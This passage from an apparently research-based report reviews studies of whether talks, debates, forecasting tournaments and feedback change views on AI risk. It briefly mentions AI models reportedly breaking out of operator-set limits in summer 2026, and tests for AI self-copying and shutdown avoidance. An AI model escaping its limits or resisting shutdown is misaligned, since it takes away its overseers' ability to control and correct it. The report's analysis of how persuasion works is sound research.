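Evidence from other topics suggests that people can come to feel close to a distant risk without changing their priorities. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after some event. The event was a cut in American science funding that left the participant waiting 14 months for a specialist appointment in one experiment (1,007 people), and a cyberattack on satellites in another (894 people). Some participants instead read a story by an expert, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

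Writing about their own lives made both risks feel closer to people than the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. Compared with the expert's story, this writing also raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, its effect on support for science funding was not statistically significant.

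Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference arose partly because satellite security divides people less. But they also switched from two questions about science funding to seven about satellites, and more questions can detect a change that two would miss. In both experiments, the effects tended to be larger for people who knew little about the subject. Neither experiment produced results about AI progress, and since most Americans have already heard a fair amount about AI, a personal story about it might move them less than one about satellites.

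A talk at Harvard University in March 2026 changed opinions about AI, at least for that evening. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people, out of an audience of about 180, who completed a survey both before and after the event.

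The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven bands and the median moved up one band. The mean rose by about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The table groups the results by how much people knew about the subject beforehand, leaving out one person who knew nothing.

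| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups gave similar estimates before the talk, but the talk moved them apart, and people who knew less about the subject ended up with higher estimates than people who knew more. The experts' row represents only two people who changed their minds, but the trend across the other groups is clear.

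The talk slightly raised the share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, from 93% to 96%. The increase was small mostly because agreement was already so high. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters had agreed with the same statement. Whether the audience's estimates became more accurate is unknown.

The talk is weak evidence of what such events can do in general. People chose to attend a lecture with an alarming title, the study had no control group, one of its two authors gave the talk, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems.

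### The 2022 persuasion tournament

People who spend half an hour or an evening on AI might change their minds less than people who argue about it for months. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) partly to test whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), the institute rewarded the 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions that nobody could settle for decades, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other skilled groups will forecast.

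*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) sets out the four stages of the tournament:

1. Participants made forecasts on their own.
2. They joined online groups of their own type, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could change their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and forecast again.
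4. Each merged group saw the forecasts and arguments of the others and could revise its own a last time.

Participants typically spent dozens of hours over four months trying to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) concludes that neither the AI experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. By the end, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

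The two sides also ended the tournament far apart on when advanced AI would arrive. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. The tournament defined advanced AI as a single system that could pass as human in a two-hour test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a particular Atari game.

Debate narrowed the differences among superforecasters but not among AI experts. During the tournament, the standard deviation of superforecasters' predicted dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%. On a question about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among experts. Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, so one person's change of mind could account for much of the increase.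 The superforecasters' results are more reliable, since about 30 answered each question.

The superforecasters came to agree with one another more, but they underestimated progress by more than the experts did on the tournament's AI questions that have since come due. In the second stage they had talked mostly to people like themselves, and they may simply have learned what their colleagues thought.

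Participants' views were also inconsistent after four months of discussion. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, about 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070, nearly the same date. The experts' answers were even less consistent, at about 61% and 36%.

Karger and colleagues suggest that months of exchanging arguments changed few participants' minds because people may look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do this more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. They argue that so little persuasion would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence impartially. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others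 were.

The tournament's design may also have contributed. The two sides did not meet until each had spent a stage with only its own members, and by then some participants were tired and did not have to write to each other. Their failure to persuade each other through online comments does not show that they could not have done so in conversation.

### Eight weeks of debate between opponents

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. Most of the 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers or general researchers who knew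 a lot about AI.

Critics of the tournament had said that the superforecasters had spent too little time on the arguments. The institute therefore asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI risk, and arranged question-and-answer sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, and the two summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

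| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe bad effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
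| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics had more reading and briefings, but the concerned participants changed their estimates more. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, while some sceptics raised theirs and others lowered them. Arguments seem to have had little to do with the concerned participants' changes, because three of the six said they had changed their minds after governments and the public started to take AI more seriously following the release of GPT-4. One of the other three gave no reason.

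The project mostly failed to bring the groups together, and nobody can yet say whether either became more accurate. It did show where they disagreed. Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, which suggests that they had not misunderstood each other. They also agreed that AI would very probably outdo people at most economically relevant mental work this century. They disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities in every field, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that followed when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

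Participants also looked for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the best into forecasting questions. The top question for bringing the two sides closer together was whether a testing organisation such as METR would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, like copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

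Some arithmetic shows why a crux is unlikely to do much more. Suppose a concerned person gives catastrophe a probability $a$ and a sceptic gives it $b$. If the crux event happens, they will change these to $a_1$ and $b_1$, and if not, to $a_0$ and $b_0$. If both think the event has probability $q$, consistency requires

$$a-b=q(a_1-b_1)+(1-q)(a_0-b_0)$$

If two people agree on how likely the event is, the gap between their estimates today equals the probability-weighted average of the gap if it happens and the gap if it does not, so they should not expect the event to bring them closer. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about its likelihood too. Suppose the concerned person thinks the event is 60% likely and would go from 25% to 30% if it happened and to 17.5% if it did not. The sceptic thinks it is only 10% likely and would go from 1% to 5.5% if it happened and to 0.5% if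 it did not. On average, the concerned person then expects the sceptic to rise to 3.5%, and the sceptic expects the concerned person to fall to about 19%, so each expects the gap to narrow mostly because the other moves.

Rosenberg and colleagues found much the same attitudes among their participants. The sceptics did not find theoretical arguments for AI risk persuasive but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without such demonstrations. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke out of the limits their operators had set, which is at least close to what the sceptics had in mind. Asking the same 22 people for new forecasts would show whether the sceptics changed their minds as they said they would.

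Adversarial collaborations have a mixed record in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars it covers said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars in those projects can often run an experiment together to see who was right, but people who disagree about the year 2100 can't.

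### Short readings for AI experts

Another explanation for why experts are hard to persuade comes from Field's survey, in which four short texts barely changed the views of people who work on AI. The texts were the excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, the magazine article, computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem, and a warning about new technologies by Bill Joy. Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading.

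Field found that respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. If a person's beliefs support one another like this, a text that challenges one belief leaves the others unchanged.

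Field suggests that many sceptics do not know the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. Among respondents who knew about research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who did not.

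These figures do not show that teaching the concepts would change minds. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its risks, so worry may lead to knowledge rather than the reverse. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that others overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The readings might have tested Field's idea, but they took less than five minutes and the groups were small.

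One respondent objected that a text had extrapolated naively from a graph, and said that anyone who could predict the future from trends would be rich from the stock market. LEAP's panellists also disagreed about whether to extend trends. Another rising curve will probably not convince this reader that AI is moving fast.

### Briefings and demonstrations for officials

None of these experiments was designed to test officials, although several organisations try to inform them. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises the research for governments. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes reports on how AI's abilities are changing, and can show ministers its findings. The effect of such work is difficult to measure because a published report reaches every ministry at the same time, leaving no comparison group that hasn't seen it.

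The institute's letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026 illustrates the problem. The prime minister called for international controls a day later, which looks like a change of priorities, but he had also spoken to company leaders that weekend, so the letter may have changed little. The letter also did not clearly make his public statements more accurate, because he soon dropped the institute's caution.

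Live demonstrations may be more promising, since the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said they would respond to that kind of evidence. But most of them were skilled forecasters, who are used to changing their minds in public, and a minister with a position to defend may react differently. A demonstration can also mislead, because an official who watches an agent break into a test network learns that this is possible, but not how often the agent fails or how much better it is than last year's agents.

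A fair test of briefings for officials would not be hard to design. The institute could brief the staff of half of Parliament's committees, chosen at random, in the spring and the rest in the autumn. In the summer it could ask both groups what current AI systems can do and how they will score on particular tests by the end of the year. The answers would show whether the briefings had made staff more accurate, and the number of questions each committee asks about AI would show whether priorities had changed.

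### Feedback compared with argument

Arguments can sometimes overcome strongly held beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites research in which a chatbot durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by presenting evidence tailored to each person. Those theories are about past events, so the chatbot could point to facts that contradicted them. But someone who says that AGI will not arrive before 2060 can reject any argument by saying that the outcome is not yet known.

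Scored forecasts show people how accurate their beliefs were. If Karger and colleagues are right that people look for confirmation more freely when nobody can prove them wrong, frequent scoring should make them do this less. The evidence from AI forecasting is encouraging but limited. Hypermind's forecasters corrected their error on one benchmark after a year but repeated it on the other. Ajeya Cotra, who regularly publishes and grades forecasts, titled a 2026 article *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

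Responses to LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact also fit the idea that feedback helps. The superforecasters, who have years of practice at comparing their predictions with results, raised their estimates more than the experts or the public did. Argument can't explain much of this, because nobody had organised a debate between the groups. But all three groups had just lived through nine months of rapid progress, and the superforecasters had more room to raise their estimates than the experts because they started lower. Their move towards the experts' estimates also doesn't show that they became more accurate.

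Even if feedback works, it may correct only the beliefs that people get scored on. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relationship to their estimates of long-term risk, so learning to predict next year's benchmark scores may not change anyone's view of jobs, disasters or the date of AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute is well placed to compare feedback with argument directly, because LEAP already has panellists, questions with clear answers and written explanations. It could randomly assign its 1,400 members of the public to three groups. One would receive a record of how far off their last forecasts were, another would read the best arguments from people who disagreed with them, and the third would receive neither. Comparing the groups' errors on the next year's questions would show which method made people more accurate.
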